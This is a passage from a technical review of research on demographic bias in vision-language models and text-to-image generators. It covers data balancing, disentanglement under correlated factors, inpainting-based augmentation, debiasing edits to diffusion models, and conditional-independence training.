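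They also argue on theoretical grounds that balancing removes the indirect link between group and occupation only if it covers every relevant proxy. If the list of proxies is incomplete, the remaining bias can increase. Nobody can list every object, colour and setting that goes with gender in web images, so a longer list isn't always an improvement.

### The effect on quality

Balancing improved CLIP's average accuracy at classifying images but made it worse at matching images with captions. Both changes were statistically significant. The researchers traced them to the drop in the number of people in the data. Balancing had removed about a quarter of the objects that a detector labelled "adult". ImageNet contains few people, so the loss did no harm there, but about 40% of the images in COCO, a common test for caption matching, have captions that mention people. When the researchers removed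 pictures of people at random, without any balancing, classification improved and matching declined in the same way.

The decline in matching was therefore a side effect of removing pictures of people, and developers may be able to avoid it. When the researchers kept the images and replaced gendered words in captions with "person" or "people", quality changed very little. Balancing didn't reduce quality in SigLIP either, whose training data had gone through an extra filter to remove badly matched captions. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and it ranked the correct COCO caption in its top five 87.1% of the time, up from 86.0%.

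Losing pictures of people might hurt an image generator more than it hurts CLIP, since a generator has to draw faces and hands, not just recognise them. Upweighting rare combinations would avoid discarding images, but the model would train on the same few pictures many times.

### More data without balancing

BiasIG recommends more diverse data when bias comes from data scarcity. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) used SigLIP models to test whether a larger web dataset would be diverse enough. They collected 100 billion image–caption pairs and drew random subsets of one billion and ten billion. They trained every model on 100 billion examples, counting repeats, so each pair in a smaller dataset was used more often.

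More data didn't change the models' default gender. The smallest model scored "male" above "female" for 83.2% of random images after training on the smallest dataset and for 85.2% after training on the largest. For the largest model, the figures were 86.8% and 86.6%. Association bias between gender and occupation didn't fall either. Neither result is surprising, since the smaller datasets were random subsets of the largest.

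The larger dataset did help with rare subjects. In one test, models identified where photographs of household items came from, and accuracy rose from 35.9% with ten billion pairs to 41.7% with 100 billion. Wang and colleagues attribute such gains partly to cultural concepts that are too rare to learn from a smaller dataset. Collecting more data can therefore help when a subject has too few examples, but raising a group's share of the data requires changing the mixture. When the researchers raised the share of seven rare languages to 1% each, the models improved in those languages and became slightly worse in common ones.

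Google has since used the balancing techniques in a released model, SigLIP 2 (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), applying them to a dataset of 10 billion images and 12 billion captions. The original SigLIP matched more than 85% of random images to "men" rather than "women", a representation bias of about 35.5%. The bias fell to 7.3% in a SigLIP 2 model of the same size, which matched about 57% of images to one gender. However, SigLIP 2 also has new training objectives and a different mixture of languages, so balancing may not explain the whole reduction. The main paper's fairness results don't include a figure for gender and occupation, where balancing had been less effective.

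*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. The choice of dataset predicted a model's bias better than any other training factor in the study, while architecture made little difference. Models trained on datasets that had been filtered with sophisticated methods to improve performance tended to be more biased. This is a correlation across existing models, so it doesn't show that the filtering caused the extra bias.

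### Four causal structures

Even perfectly balanced data doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore the correlation. Schrouff and colleagues found that whether joint balancing works for classifiers depends on how the features, the label and the unwanted factor are causally related.

In their simplest test, the classifier had to decide whether a handwritten digit was small or large, and the top of each image contained red or blue noise. In the original data, the colour strongly predicted the answer. The researchers tested each classifier on images without this correlation and reported its accuracy for the worst-performing combination of digit and colour. Joint balancing raised this accuracy from 0.380 to 0.836. The researchers also could no longer recover the colour from the classifier's internal representation, which suggests that it had stopped using the colour.

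In this test, the digit and the noise affect separate parts of the image, and they are correlated only because a common cause influences both. Balancing worked much less well with the other three structures.

| Causal structure | Test | Worst-group accuracy after joint balancing | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and unwanted factor affect separate features | Digits with coloured noise | 0.836 | Joint balancing |
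| The input causes the label | Helpfulness of reviews | 0.399 | A training penalty, without balancing |
| Another factor is correlated with both | Digits with noise and a green cross | 0.555 | A method that covers several factors |
| One feature depends on both | Digits whose label also affects the colour | 0.000 | A training penalty |

The green cross appeared at the top left or top right and was correlated with both the digit and the noise. The researchers balanced the digit against the colour but not against the cross, so the classifier could use the cross instead. Its worst-group accuracy was 0.555, barely better than guessing between two answers. Proxies are meant to solve this problem. An image generator could have the same problem. If a developer balanced group against wealth but ignored cars, the prompt "a rich person by a luxury car" might still produce mostly members of A.

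In the test with entangled signals, the noise was one colour when the digit belonged to a particular class and the unwanted factor was absent, and the other colour otherwise. Every image with the rarer colour therefore showed a digit of that class, even after the researchers had made the digit and the unwanted factor independent. The classifier learned to rely on the colour, and it got essentially every image in one group wrong when the colour no longer depended on the digit.

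In the review test, the text of a product review helps determine whether readers find it helpful, whereas in the digit test, the digit determines what the image looks like. The researchers added artificial endings, correlated with the ratings, to common words such as "the" and "my". Joint balancing gave an accuracy of 0.574, compared with 0.658 for a classifier trained on equal numbers of helpful and unhelpful reviews.

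This comparison overstates how much accuracy is lost by balancing, because each classifier was tested on the kind of data it was trained on, and the first could use the endings as a clue. On data without the correlation, the jointly balanced classifier was slightly more accurate overall, at 0.583 against 0.558, and its worst-group accuracy was 0.399 against 0.092. Both classifiers were still poor. A different remedy worked better on the original data, which is stronger evidence against balancing here.

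### Why balancing can interfere with other remedies

That remedy was regularization, which adds a penalty during training. Here, the penalty discourages the classifier from making different predictions for reviews with different word endings. In the review test, the classifier was less accurate with both the penalty and joint balancing than with the penalty alone, although the two methods aim to remove the same dependence.

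A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose there are 400 reviews, half of them well written. Half of the well-written reviews and half of the badly written ones have ending 1, and the rest have ending 2. Ending 1 happens to be common for products whose buyers are generous with their ratings. Readers find these reviews helpful:

| | Ending 1 | Ending 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Well written | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
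| Badly written | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

Helpful reviews make up 70% of the reviews with ending 1 and 30% of those with ending 2. Joint balancing brings both figures to 50% by giving less weight to helpful reviews with ending 1 and more weight to unhelpful ones. But most of the helpful reviews with ending 1 are well written and most of the unhelpful ones are not, so balancing reduces well-written reviews from 50% to about 40% of those with ending 1. It raises them from 50% to about 60% of those with ending 2.

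Joint balancing has removed the correlation between ending and rating but created one between ending and writing quality. A penalty that forces predictions to be the same for both endings would now prevent the classifier from using some of its information about writing quality. The same penalty would not cause this problem with the original data.

Adding the penalty to balanced data had different effects across the digit tests. It made little difference when digit and colour affected separate features, but a moderate penalty helped considerably when the signals were entangled. With the green cross, the penalty reduced worst-group accuracy to chance, probably because the classifier came to rely on the cross alone.

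BiasIG's rule suggests using both remedies when a dataset has both scarcity and an association, as Dataset 3 does. These results show that a developer can't assume their benefits will add together, although the penalty tested here is only similar in purpose to full disentanglement. The particular failures in these tests may not occur in generators, which learn to produce images from captions instead of predicting a label.

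Schrouff and colleagues also used the different patterns of failure to diagnose a real dataset. In CelebA, about half of the women but only 7% of the men have blond hair. A classifier trained to detect blond hair had a worst-group accuracy of 0.314. Joint balancing raised this to 0.674, still well below the overall accuracy of 0.839. Starting from a model already trained on ImageNet raised worst-group accuracy to 0.726 but hardly reduced the difference in errors between men and women. Training on the original data with the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy to 0.146. The penalty had caused a similar collapse in the test with the green cross, so the researchers suspect that another factor is correlated with both gender and hair colour. But they didn't identify the factor, and the result with the penalty varied a lot between training runs.

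### Changing the person and keeping the scene

Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, tried to avoid needing a list of proxies. Even if a dataset balances gender against dogs, pizzas and sofas separately, a model can still use the combination of all three as a proxy for gender. It can also use unlabelled features, such as the colours in an image or the distance between a person and an object.

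The researchers used inpainting instead of resampling. They removed the person from each image and had a diffusion model fill the gap, once with a woman and once with a man. Both versions have the same background, so everything outside the repainted area is independent of gender, whether or not anyone has labelled it.

The inpainting model has its own biases and might, for example, give women brighter clothes, so the researchers generated 30 versions for each gender and kept the one that best matched the prompt, the original objects and the original colours. They then trained models to name the objects in an image. To test whether a model inferred gender from the surroundings, they hid the people in real test images and compared how often it predicted a man and a woman. A ratio of 1 means it predicted both equally often.

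| Training data | Ratio | Average precision at naming objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 6.3 | 66.4 |
| Oversampling rarer combinations | 3.8 | 62.6 |
| Subsampling common combinations | 2.0 | 58.3 |
| Original and repainted images | 4.6 | 66.9 |
| Repainted images only | 1.1 | 66.0 |

The repainted images nearly eliminated this bias with almost no loss of precision, while both kinds of resampling made the model noticeably worse at naming objects. The predicted objects still revealed more about gender than the real objects did, but a separate measure of this excess fell from 13.4 to 7.5. Results were similar for captioning models.

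Mixing original and repainted images worked less well because it created a new spurious correlation. The original dataset had more men than women, so balancing it required more repainted women than repainted men, and models learned to associate signs of repainting with women. Hirota and colleagues confirmed this by repainting random body parts in the test images without changing anyone's gender. One model trained on the mixture predicted 3.7 men for every woman in the original test images, but 1.5 in the repainted ones. For a model trained only on repainted images, the ratio barely changed, from 1.9 to 1.8.

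The method also doesn't preserve the scene perfectly. When people compared 300 original images with the selected versions, they judged the nearby objects to be similar in only 57% of cases and the objects' colours to be similar in 46%. Without the selection step, these figures were 9% and 7%. Some of the remaining differences could be related to gender.

Repainted images could be riskier for training a generator than for training a classifier. A classifier can ignore signs of inpainting if they are equally common for men and women, but a generator learns to reproduce them. It might also copy the inpainting model's stereotypes about clothing and appearance.

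### The missing experiment on image generators

Tests of text-to-image generators pretrained on jointly balanced data are hard to find, even among papers from 2025 and 2026. Roos and colleagues trained a diffusion model on faces in which age is correlated with gender, but varied the sampling settings, not the balance of the data.

Much of the research on generators tries to correct finished models, probably in part because training takes so much computing time. Each of the CLIP models typically took 1.3 days to train on 64 of Google's specialised chips, and a large image generator can take far longer. Another reason is access. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) points out that rebalancing and other training-based methods require access to the training data or the model's parameters, which makes them hard to apply to closed or already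 deployed systems.

A smaller experiment should still be feasible. Girrbach and colleagues offer their gender and race labels for LAION-400M to researchers on request, and suggest using their annotations to rebalance the dataset. Researchers could train the same small generator on the original data, a group-balanced version and a jointly balanced version, then compare each group's share of the images generated from paired neutral prompts. They would need to balance the gender-neutral captions separately and keep the text encoder the same, because otherwise any remaining bias could come from the captions or the encoder.

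## Disentanglement methods trained on correlated data

BiasIG recommends disentanglement algorithms for bias that comes from a learned correlation, but these algorithms usually have to learn to separate the correlated factors using the same data that contain the correlation. Researchers have studied whether the algorithms can do this, mainly with simple generative models and classifiers, and more recently by editing image generators.

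### Foot length and body height

*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager et al., 2021) uses foot length and body height to illustrate the problem. Tall people tend to have long feet, so a model trained on pictures of people may represent both with a single "size" factor, even though anyone can imagine a tall person with small feet. A disentangled model would have a separate variable for each, so a user could lengthen the feet without changing the height.

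Much of the research on disentanglement uses variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers called latent variables, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from them. To generate a new image, the VAE draws latent variables at random from a fixed distribution, usually one in which they are independent, and decodes them. Disentanglement methods add a training penalty meant to make each latent variable correspond to one factor.

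Researchers had mostly tested disentanglement methods on artificial datasets in which all factors vary independently, as if small feet were equally common among short and tall people. Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models on similar datasets, most of them with a correlation added.

### What the models learned

The datasets contain simple images of an object in a room (Shapes3D), flat shapes (dSprites) and a robot arm (MPI3D). In each dataset, the researchers correlated one pair of factors and let the others vary independently. The most common combinations lay on a straight line that paired low values of one factor with low values of the other, and high values with high. Other combinations became less likely the further they were from the line, following a bell curve. The width of this curve, σ, set the strength of the correlation, with a smaller σ making it stronger. For each dataset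 and strength, the researchers trained 180 models using six VAE methods. They then scored how much the two correlated factors shared latent variables, with higher scores meaning more entanglement.

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle (Shapes3D) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Orientation and horizontal position (dSprites) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
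| Two movements of the arm (MPI3D) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The median score for the other pairs stayed between 0.08 and 0.16. Stronger correlations made the correlated pair more entangled in all three datasets, although the effect was large only in Shapes3D. The methods could still separate weakly correlated factors. Standard disentanglement scores, which cover all the factors together, didn't reveal the problem.

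When two factors were strongly correlated in Shapes3D, the models typically used two latent variables to represent them, but each variable changed both factors. One variable followed the trend in the data, and the other moved across it. In the example of feet and height, one variable would control overall size and the other would control whether the feet are large for the person's height.

The researchers found that one strongly entangled model could still reconstruct objects whose size and viewing angle had essentially zero probability of occurring together in training. But a user who adjusted either of the model's two entangled variables would change both size and angle.

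### Why a disentangled model fits the data less well

Dataset 2 from the first section shows why training can favour entanglement. A fills 80% of the images of rich people and 20% of the images of poor people. Suppose a generator has two independent random switches, one for wealth and one for group, each set to 50%. It is perfectly disentangled, but it produces each of the four combinations 25% of the time, whereas the data contain rich A and poor B 40% of the time each and the other two combinations 10% each. The average log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, is lower than the best possible value by

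$$0.8\ln\frac{0.40}{0.25} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.10}{0.25} \approx 0.19$$

per image.

Now suppose one switch sets whether the person is rich or poor, and the other sets whether they belong to the typical group for that level of wealth, which they do 80% of the time. These switches are also independent, and they reproduce Dataset 2 exactly. But flipping the wealth switch also changes the person's group. A training method that rewards only fit would select this generator.

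Träuble and colleagues prove a general version of this result as their Proposition 1. Let c be the true factors, with distribution p\*(c), and let z be the model's latent variables, with a fixed distribution p(z). The model generates images with probability

$$p_\theta(x) = \int p_\theta(x \mid z)\,p(z)\,dz$$

The proposition makes three assumptions:

- The latent variables are independent, so p(z) is the product of the separate distributions p(z<sub>i</sub>).
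- The true factors are not independent, so p\*(c) is not the product of the separate distributions p\*(c<sub>i</sub>).
- A smooth one-to-one function with a smooth inverse turns the distribution of the true factors into that of the latent variables.

Under these assumptions, the model can match the true distribution of images, p\*(x), if and only if its latent variables are entangled with respect to the true factors. The latent variables are disentangled if each depends on exactly one factor. Formally, the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the factors is diagonal once the variables are in the right order.

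The proof assumes that the model generates the correct image for any set of factors and only has to learn how factors and latent variables correspond. If each factor depends on its own latent variable and the latent variables are independent, the factors in the generated images must be independent too. Because the true factors are not independent, the model gives too much probability to combinations that are rare or absent in the data, such as very tall people with tiny feet. Its likelihood is therefore below the optimum. The function in the third assumption, by contrast, gives an entangled model that fits the data perfectly.

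The result depends on the latent variables being independent. A model that allowed them to be correlated could have one latent variable for wealth, another for group, and a separate record of how often their values occur together. It could fit Dataset 2 perfectly and still be disentangled, and a developer could then change the record without retraining the rest of the model.

The proposition also doesn't cover text-to-image models directly, because group and occupation are categories, not continuous quantities, and the prompt determines some of the factors. But training similarly favors keeping the correlation. On Dataset 2, a model that drew A for half of the prompts about rich people would fit its training images less well than one that drew A for 80% of them. The developer has to use something other than fit to those images to make the model separate the two factors.

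### Labels and pairs of images

Träuble and colleagues found that two kinds of extra information helped. The first was a small number of labels, used after training. They identified the two entangled latent variables in each Shapes3D model, used linear regression to predict the true factors from them, and replaced the variables with the predictions. With 100 labelled images, the entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 for the strongest correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 for the next strongest. Using 10,000 made little further difference.

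Linear regression can fail when a factor has no natural order, as with colours, or when the correlation involves more than two latent variables. A nonlinear function sometimes worked better. Race and occupation have no natural order either, so a hundred labels may not be enough to separate one from the other.

The other was pairs of images that differed in only one factor, without labels saying which one. Successive frames of a video can provide such pairs if, for example, only one joint of a robot arm moves. Models trained on these pairs were much better disentangled and often got a perfect score, however strong the correlation was. The pairs helped by providing the information that every other factor had stayed the same, not by breaking the correlation. When a pair differed in one of the correlated factors, the difference was usually very small.

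This is harder to arrange for people. Nobody can photograph the same person as a member of another race, and Träuble and colleagues acknowledge that interventions on sensitive attributes may be impossible. Hirota and colleagues came fairly close by repainting images so that each pair shows a man and a woman in the same scene, but the inpainting model sometimes also changed nearby objects.

Disentanglement requires extra information even when the factors are uncorrelated, because many entangled models fit the data as well as the disentangled one. Correlation makes the problem worse, because some entangled models then fit better than the disentangled one.

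### Why forcing independence fails

Many disentanglement methods train the parts of a representation to be statistically independent, which works only if the factors themselves are independent. When the factors are correlated, this training fails even if every factor is labeled.

Suppose an encoder for Dataset 2 stores wealth in one part of its representation and group in another, and both parts are always correct. When the first part is "rich", the second part is A 80% of the time. The parts are therefore dependent, although the encoder has separated the factors perfectly. The encoder could make the parts independent only by recording wealth or group less accurately.

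Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, prove this for any two correlated attributes. If the parts of the representation are independent, at least one of them can't contain all the information about its attribute. They propose a weaker requirement, conditional independence:

$$I(z_1; z_2 \mid s_1) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(z_1; z_2 \mid s_2) = 0$$

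Here s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> are the attributes, z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> are the parts that represent them, and I is the mutual information, or how much one variable reveals about another. Each condition compares only examples that have the same value of an attribute. In an example from Funke and colleagues, countries that eat more chocolate also win more Nobel prizes per person. Wealth explains much of this link, so chocolate consumption reveals less about prizes among equally wealthy countries.

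The accurate encoder for Dataset 2 meets both conditions. Among rich people, the wealth part always has the value "rich", so it carries no information about group. If the encoder gave members of A a higher wealth score than equally rich members of B, it would violate the condition and incur the penalty.

To compare the objectives, Funke and colleagues used a linear model that estimates two factors from noisy measurements. The factors had a correlation of 0.8 in training, and the table shows how much of their variance each model explained.

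| Training objective | Test correlation 0.8 | Test correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate prediction only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Prediction and independence | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Prediction and conditional independence | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The model trained only for accuracy estimated each factor as 0.81 times its own measurement plus 0.14 times the other. If the factors were foot length and height, it would estimate foot length partly from height. This compensates for noise as long as the correlation lasts. Forcing independence made the model subtract 0.46 times the other measurement, which made it less accurate both with and without the correlation. With conditional independence, the model used only the relevant measurement. It was one percentage point less accurate than the first model on correlated data, but its accuracy didn't fall when the correlation disappeared.

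The researchers used a second network to enforce conditional independence in neural networks. They took examples with the same value of one attribute and swapped parts of their representations. They trained the second network to distinguish swapped representations from original ones, and trained the encoder to prevent it from doing so. On a version of CelebA in which most men smiled and most women didn't, the model failed to recognise 49% of the non-smiling men after ordinary training and 25% with the new method.

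The method requires discrete attributes, and someone has to decide in advance which correlations the model should ignore. Funke and colleagues tested it on prediction, not image generation, though Gaudi and colleagues' penalty for diffusion models also relies on conditional independence.

### Rebalancing and disentanglement compared

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared disentanglement with rebalancing on the same data, separately and together. Their benchmark concerns classifiers that might use an irrelevant feature, called a shortcut, instead of signs of disease. It includes three tasks:

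- On handwritten digits, the classifier had to distinguish 0–4 from 5–9, and the shortcut was the thickness of the strokes.
- On chest X-rays, it had to detect fluid around the lungs, and the shortcut was the patient's sex.
- On eye scans, it had to detect deposits called drusen, and the shortcut was an artificial filter that imitated noise.

Each label was split about evenly in the training data, but 95% of the images had the usual pairing of label and shortcut. In the digit dataset, nearly all the low digits were thin and nearly all the high ones were thick. These datasets resemble a more extreme Dataset 2, with no representation bias and an association bias of about 0.9. Under BiasIG's rule, the remedy would therefore be disentanglement.

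Rebalancing meant repeating images of the rarer combinations. The adversarial method trained the encoder to prevent a second classifier from identifying the shortcut. The other three methods split the representation into one part for the diagnosis and one for the shortcut, and penalised dependence between them, as measured by distance correlation, mutual information estimated by a neural network (MINE), or maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

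The hardest test reversed the correlation, so that 95% of the images had the pairing that was rare in training. The table shows AUROC, the percentage chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 50 is no better than guessing. The second number in each pair is the result with rebalancing.

| Method, without / with rebalancing | Digits | Chest X-rays | Eye scans |
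|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88 / 97 | 46 / 84 | 74 / 90 |
| Adversarial | 96 / 96 | 64 / 72 | 93 / 92 |
| Distance correlation | 92 / 98 | 49 / 85 | 88 / 98 |
| MINE | 98 / 97 | 85 / 84 | 97 / 97 |
| MMD | 91 / 97 | 49 / 77 | 82 / 93 |

Müller and Berens found that distance correlation with rebalancing performed most consistently. MINE did about as well without rebalancing, but it took 501 minutes to train on the digits, compared with three minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing. Rebalancing alone accounted for most of the improvement. On the chest X-rays, it scored 84 and the combination scored 85, a difference within the variation between training runs. Distance correlation alone scored 49, so a developer who followed BiasIG's rule and used only disentanglement could have done much worse.

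The result from Funke and colleagues may explain why distance correlation needed rebalancing. The diagnosis and the shortcut were correlated in the original data, so a penalty on all dependence conflicted with predicting the two accurately. Rebalancing made the diagnosis and the shortcut independent, which removed the conflict. However, MINE also penalises all dependence and worked well without rebalancing, so this can't be the whole explanation.

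MMD only measures whether the two parts have the same distribution, so two identical copies would pass despite being completely dependent. This fits the results on the eye scans, where both parts contained a lot of information about both the disease and the filter.

Müller and Berens also checked whether a simple classifier could identify the shortcut from the part of the representation meant for the diagnosis. For sex in the chest X-rays, the classifier's accuracy was 85% after ordinary training and 67% after rebalancing. Adding distance correlation to rebalancing reduced it to 54%, close to chance. For digits, rebalancing greatly improved the diagnosis but didn't reduce this leakage. The model had mostly stopped relying on the shortcut, but its representation still contained information about it. In a generator, such leftover information might show up in the images.

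The benefits depended on the strength of the correlation. On the digits, none of the methods helped much until the usual pairing made up more than 85% of the images, whereas on the chest X-rays several helped at 70–85%. The benchmark also had only one known shortcut per task, but models may switch to another shortcut when a developer removes the first.

### Removing gender from the word for an occupation

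A classifier can succeed by ignoring demographic group, but an image generator has to give each person it depicts a particular appearance. Most attempts to disentangle group and occupation in text-to-image models edit a trained model or adjust it during generation.

One approach changes the numerical representation, or embedding, of the prompt. *Negation without Confusion* (2026) describes the simplest version. If x is the embedding of "dentist" and v is that of "man", the edited embedding is

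$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\,v$$

This method subtracts the component of "dentist" that points in the direction of "man". It works only if a single direction captures the unwanted association, and the paper notes that general object concepts have no such direction. "Man" also carries information besides gender, such as being an adult, and subtracting it could remove that too.

*Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) finds gender directions that depend on the profession. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a representation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Steering along these directions reduced gender bias, while image quality and the match with the prompt stayed about the same. These scores are encouraging, but they don't measure whether age or clothing changed along with gender.

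Debiasing can also overcorrect. According to *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees Across Modalities* (2026), many debiased models struggle to draw the group that used to dominate, even when the prompt names it. A model might draw equal numbers of male and female doctors when the prompt doesn't specify gender, but often fail when asked for a male doctor. In that case, the edit has balanced the output without separating gender from occupation. An evaluation that used only neutral prompts would miss this failure.

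### Edits that change other attributes

*Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that correcting gender for "nurse" also changed the nurses' ethnicity and age. The share of elderly nurses rose from almost none to 33.5%. Correcting ethnicity for "firefighter" reduced the share of young firefighters from 68.5% to 26.5%. The researchers attribute these side effects to entanglement in the model. They welcome the extra diversity, but an unintended change in age could also go in an unwanted direction.

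Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, found a more troubling side effect, in which reducing one bias made another association visible. They generated images from the prompt "face of successful man with his house" and used earlier methods to vary the man's race. The methods also changed the house, and some racial groups were shown with poorer or more run-down homes.

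Park and colleagues' own method, Entanglement-Free Attention, picks a group at random with equal probability and adds its features through the model's attention layers, which link words to regions of the image. They trained it on generated pictures of each group, with masks marking the person. It learned to change only the person, and it doesn't need masks when generating images.

They tested it with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 36 occupations. Their bias score converts directly into the average share of the more common gender. The similarity score compares each edited image with the one the original model produced from the same random noise, and a score of 1 means they are identical.

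| Method | Average share of the more common gender | Similarity to the original image |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86% | – |
| Concept Algebra | 80% | 0.823 |
| Finetuning Diffusion | 74% | 0.814 |
| UCE | 67% | 0.757 |
| Interpret Diffusion | 63% | 0.616 |
| Entanglement-Free Attention | 53% | 0.916 |

Among the four earlier methods, those with more balanced output produced images less similar to the originals. Part of this trade-off is unavoidable, because changing a man into a woman changes the picture, and a method that leaves most images alone gets a high similarity score. But Entanglement-Free Attention had both the most balanced output and the highest similarity. It also did best on separate measures of only the area outside the person, so it preserved the background better.

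Removing the masks made the output slightly more balanced and lowered similarity only to 0.888. The method still needed pictures known to show a particular group, so it too relied on information beyond the original correlated data. It also picks the group at random, which overrides the link between occupation and gender but leaves that link in the underlying model.

Other recent methods offer mainly visual evidence. *DebFilter* (2026) edits one word's contribution inside the attention layers, and its examples for "farmer" and "sheriff" show changes mostly on the person, with the same layout and background. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) swaps one part of the representation between CelebA faces, which mainly changes features related to gender. The swap keeps most, but not all, of the identity, pose and facial structure, so the separation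 appears incomplete. Selected pictures also can't show how often an edit fails.

### Balanced output without separate concepts

*BiasMap* (Chakraborty, Faklaris and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how well a model internally separates a demographic group from a profession. It uses attention maps, which show the parts of an image that a word influences most. The researchers made one map for the group and one for the profession, kept the regions with the highest attention, and divided the area where these regions overlap by the total area they cover. They found that existing fairness methods may narrow the gap between groups in the output but often fail to separate the two concepts. Their own method adjusts the image during denoising to reduce the overlap.

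It isn't clear how low the overlap should be. A nurse's gender and profession are both visible on the same person, so the maps should overlap somewhat even in an unbiased model. A large overlap shows that two concepts affect the same region, but not that changing one would change the other. A more direct test would be to change the profession while holding the random noise fixed, then check whether the person's gender changes.

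*Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (Mansi, Kori and Leofante, 2026) argues that some edits fail because they change only one component. The text encoder and the denoiser, which produces the image, have adapted to each other. If only the text encoder is edited, the denoiser receives unfamiliar input and may not produce a nurse when prompted for one. If only the denoiser is edited, it still receives a representation of "nurse" that is skewed towards women.

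CO-ALIGN first adjusts the text encoder so that "nurse" is equally similar to "male nurse" and "female nurse", then adjusts the denoiser to match. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 500 images for each of four occupations, the gender score improved from 0.564 to 0.032, which corresponds to the more common gender's share falling from roughly 90% to 52%. CO-ALIGN also produced 88% fewer images that didn't show the requested occupation than the original model.

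The comparison with other methods only partly supports their argument. Fine-tuning the text encoder alone achieved a gender score of 0.050, almost as good as CO-ALIGN's, but image quality was much worse. DiffLens, which edits only the denoiser, scored 0.046 and produced better images than the original model. Editing one component can therefore be enough for gender, but the advantage of editing both was much clearer for race, where CO-ALIGN scored 0.043, text-encoder fine-tuning 0.198 and DiffLens 0.401.

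Making "nurse" equally similar to both genders is also different from removing gender from it. The developer has to name the occupation and the groups in advance, and a group left off the list gets no correction. Adjusting the text encoder takes about five minutes on one high-end graphics processor, and adjusting the denoiser takes about three hours. Applying CO-ALIGN to SDXL or to newer transformer-based generators would require a new way of measuring which concepts the denoiser links.

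## Diffusion models trained with rare or missing combinations

Rebalancing and disentanglement both get harder as a combination of group and context becomes rarer. If the combination is missing, there are no images to reweight. For example, a dataset might have a million images of women and a million of plumbers but none of female plumbers, a gap that is both a scarcity and a correlation.

A conditional diffusion model learns to predict the noise in an image given conditions such as "digit 4" and "green". The developer leaves out some conditions at random during training, so the model can also make predictions given "digit 4" alone or no condition.

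### Rare combinations and missing ones

In the experiment mentioned in the first section, a diffusion model could draw rare pairings of digit and colour but not missing ones. Gaudi and colleagues used ten digits and ten colours, and trained models on three versions of the data. In the first, all 100 combinations were equally common. In the second, each digit had two usual colours, each on about 25% of its images, and the other eight colours were each on about 6%. In the third, digits appeared only in their usual colours, so 81 of the 100 combinations were missing.

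The researchers then generated digits either by giving the model both conditions together or by combining its prediction for the digit alone with its prediction for the colour alone. The table shows how often the picture had the requested digit and colour. For the third version, it covers only the missing combinations.

| Training data | Both conditions together | Separate predictions combined | Dependence |
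|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations equally common | 99.98% | 98.15% | 0.16 |
| All present, some rarer | 99.98% | 86.10% | 0.30 |
| 81 of 100 missing | 33.14% | 7.40% | 2.75 |

The last column measures how far the model violates conditional independence. If x is an image and c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> are its digit and colour, conditional independence means that

$$p(c_1, c_2 \mid x) = p(c_1 \mid x)\,p(c_2 \mid x)$$

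In other words, once you can see the picture, knowing its colour should not further help you identify the digit. Gaudi and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the diffusion model itself, by checking which conditions gave the most accurate noise predictions. They measured the difference between the two sides with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The published values exceed 1, which is normally the maximum, so they must be on a different scale and are useful only for comparing models within the experiment.

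The violation arises because the model learns each condition from the images that have it. If every 4 in the data is one of two colours, the model learns those colours as part of the condition "4" and predicts poorly for a 4 in a third colour.

The same thing happens with faces. *Compositional World Knowledge Leads to High Utility Synthetic Data* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) trained a diffusion model on CelebA with all the blond women removed. Dependence between hair colour and gender was 1.68, compared with 0.37 for a model trained on all four combinations. The share of pictures with the requested attributes was 41.33%, compared with 96.58% for the model trained on all four. When asked for blond women, the model sometimes generated people with beards, because every blond person in its training data was a man.

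### Making the conditions add up

The researchers' method, CoInD, adds a penalty to ordinary training. If ε(c) is the model's noise prediction under condition c, and ε(∅) is its prediction without any condition, the penalty for two conditions is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CI}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| \left[\epsilon(c_1,c_2)-\epsilon(\varnothing)\right] - \left[\epsilon(c_1)-\epsilon(\varnothing)\right] - \left[\epsilon(c_2)-\epsilon(\varnothing)\right] \big\|^2$$

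Each bracket is the change in the prediction when the model receives a condition. The penalty is zero if the change from both conditions together equals the sum of the changes from each alone. The full training objective is the usual prediction error plus λ times this penalty. If λ is too large, the model minimizes the penalty by ignoring the conditions.

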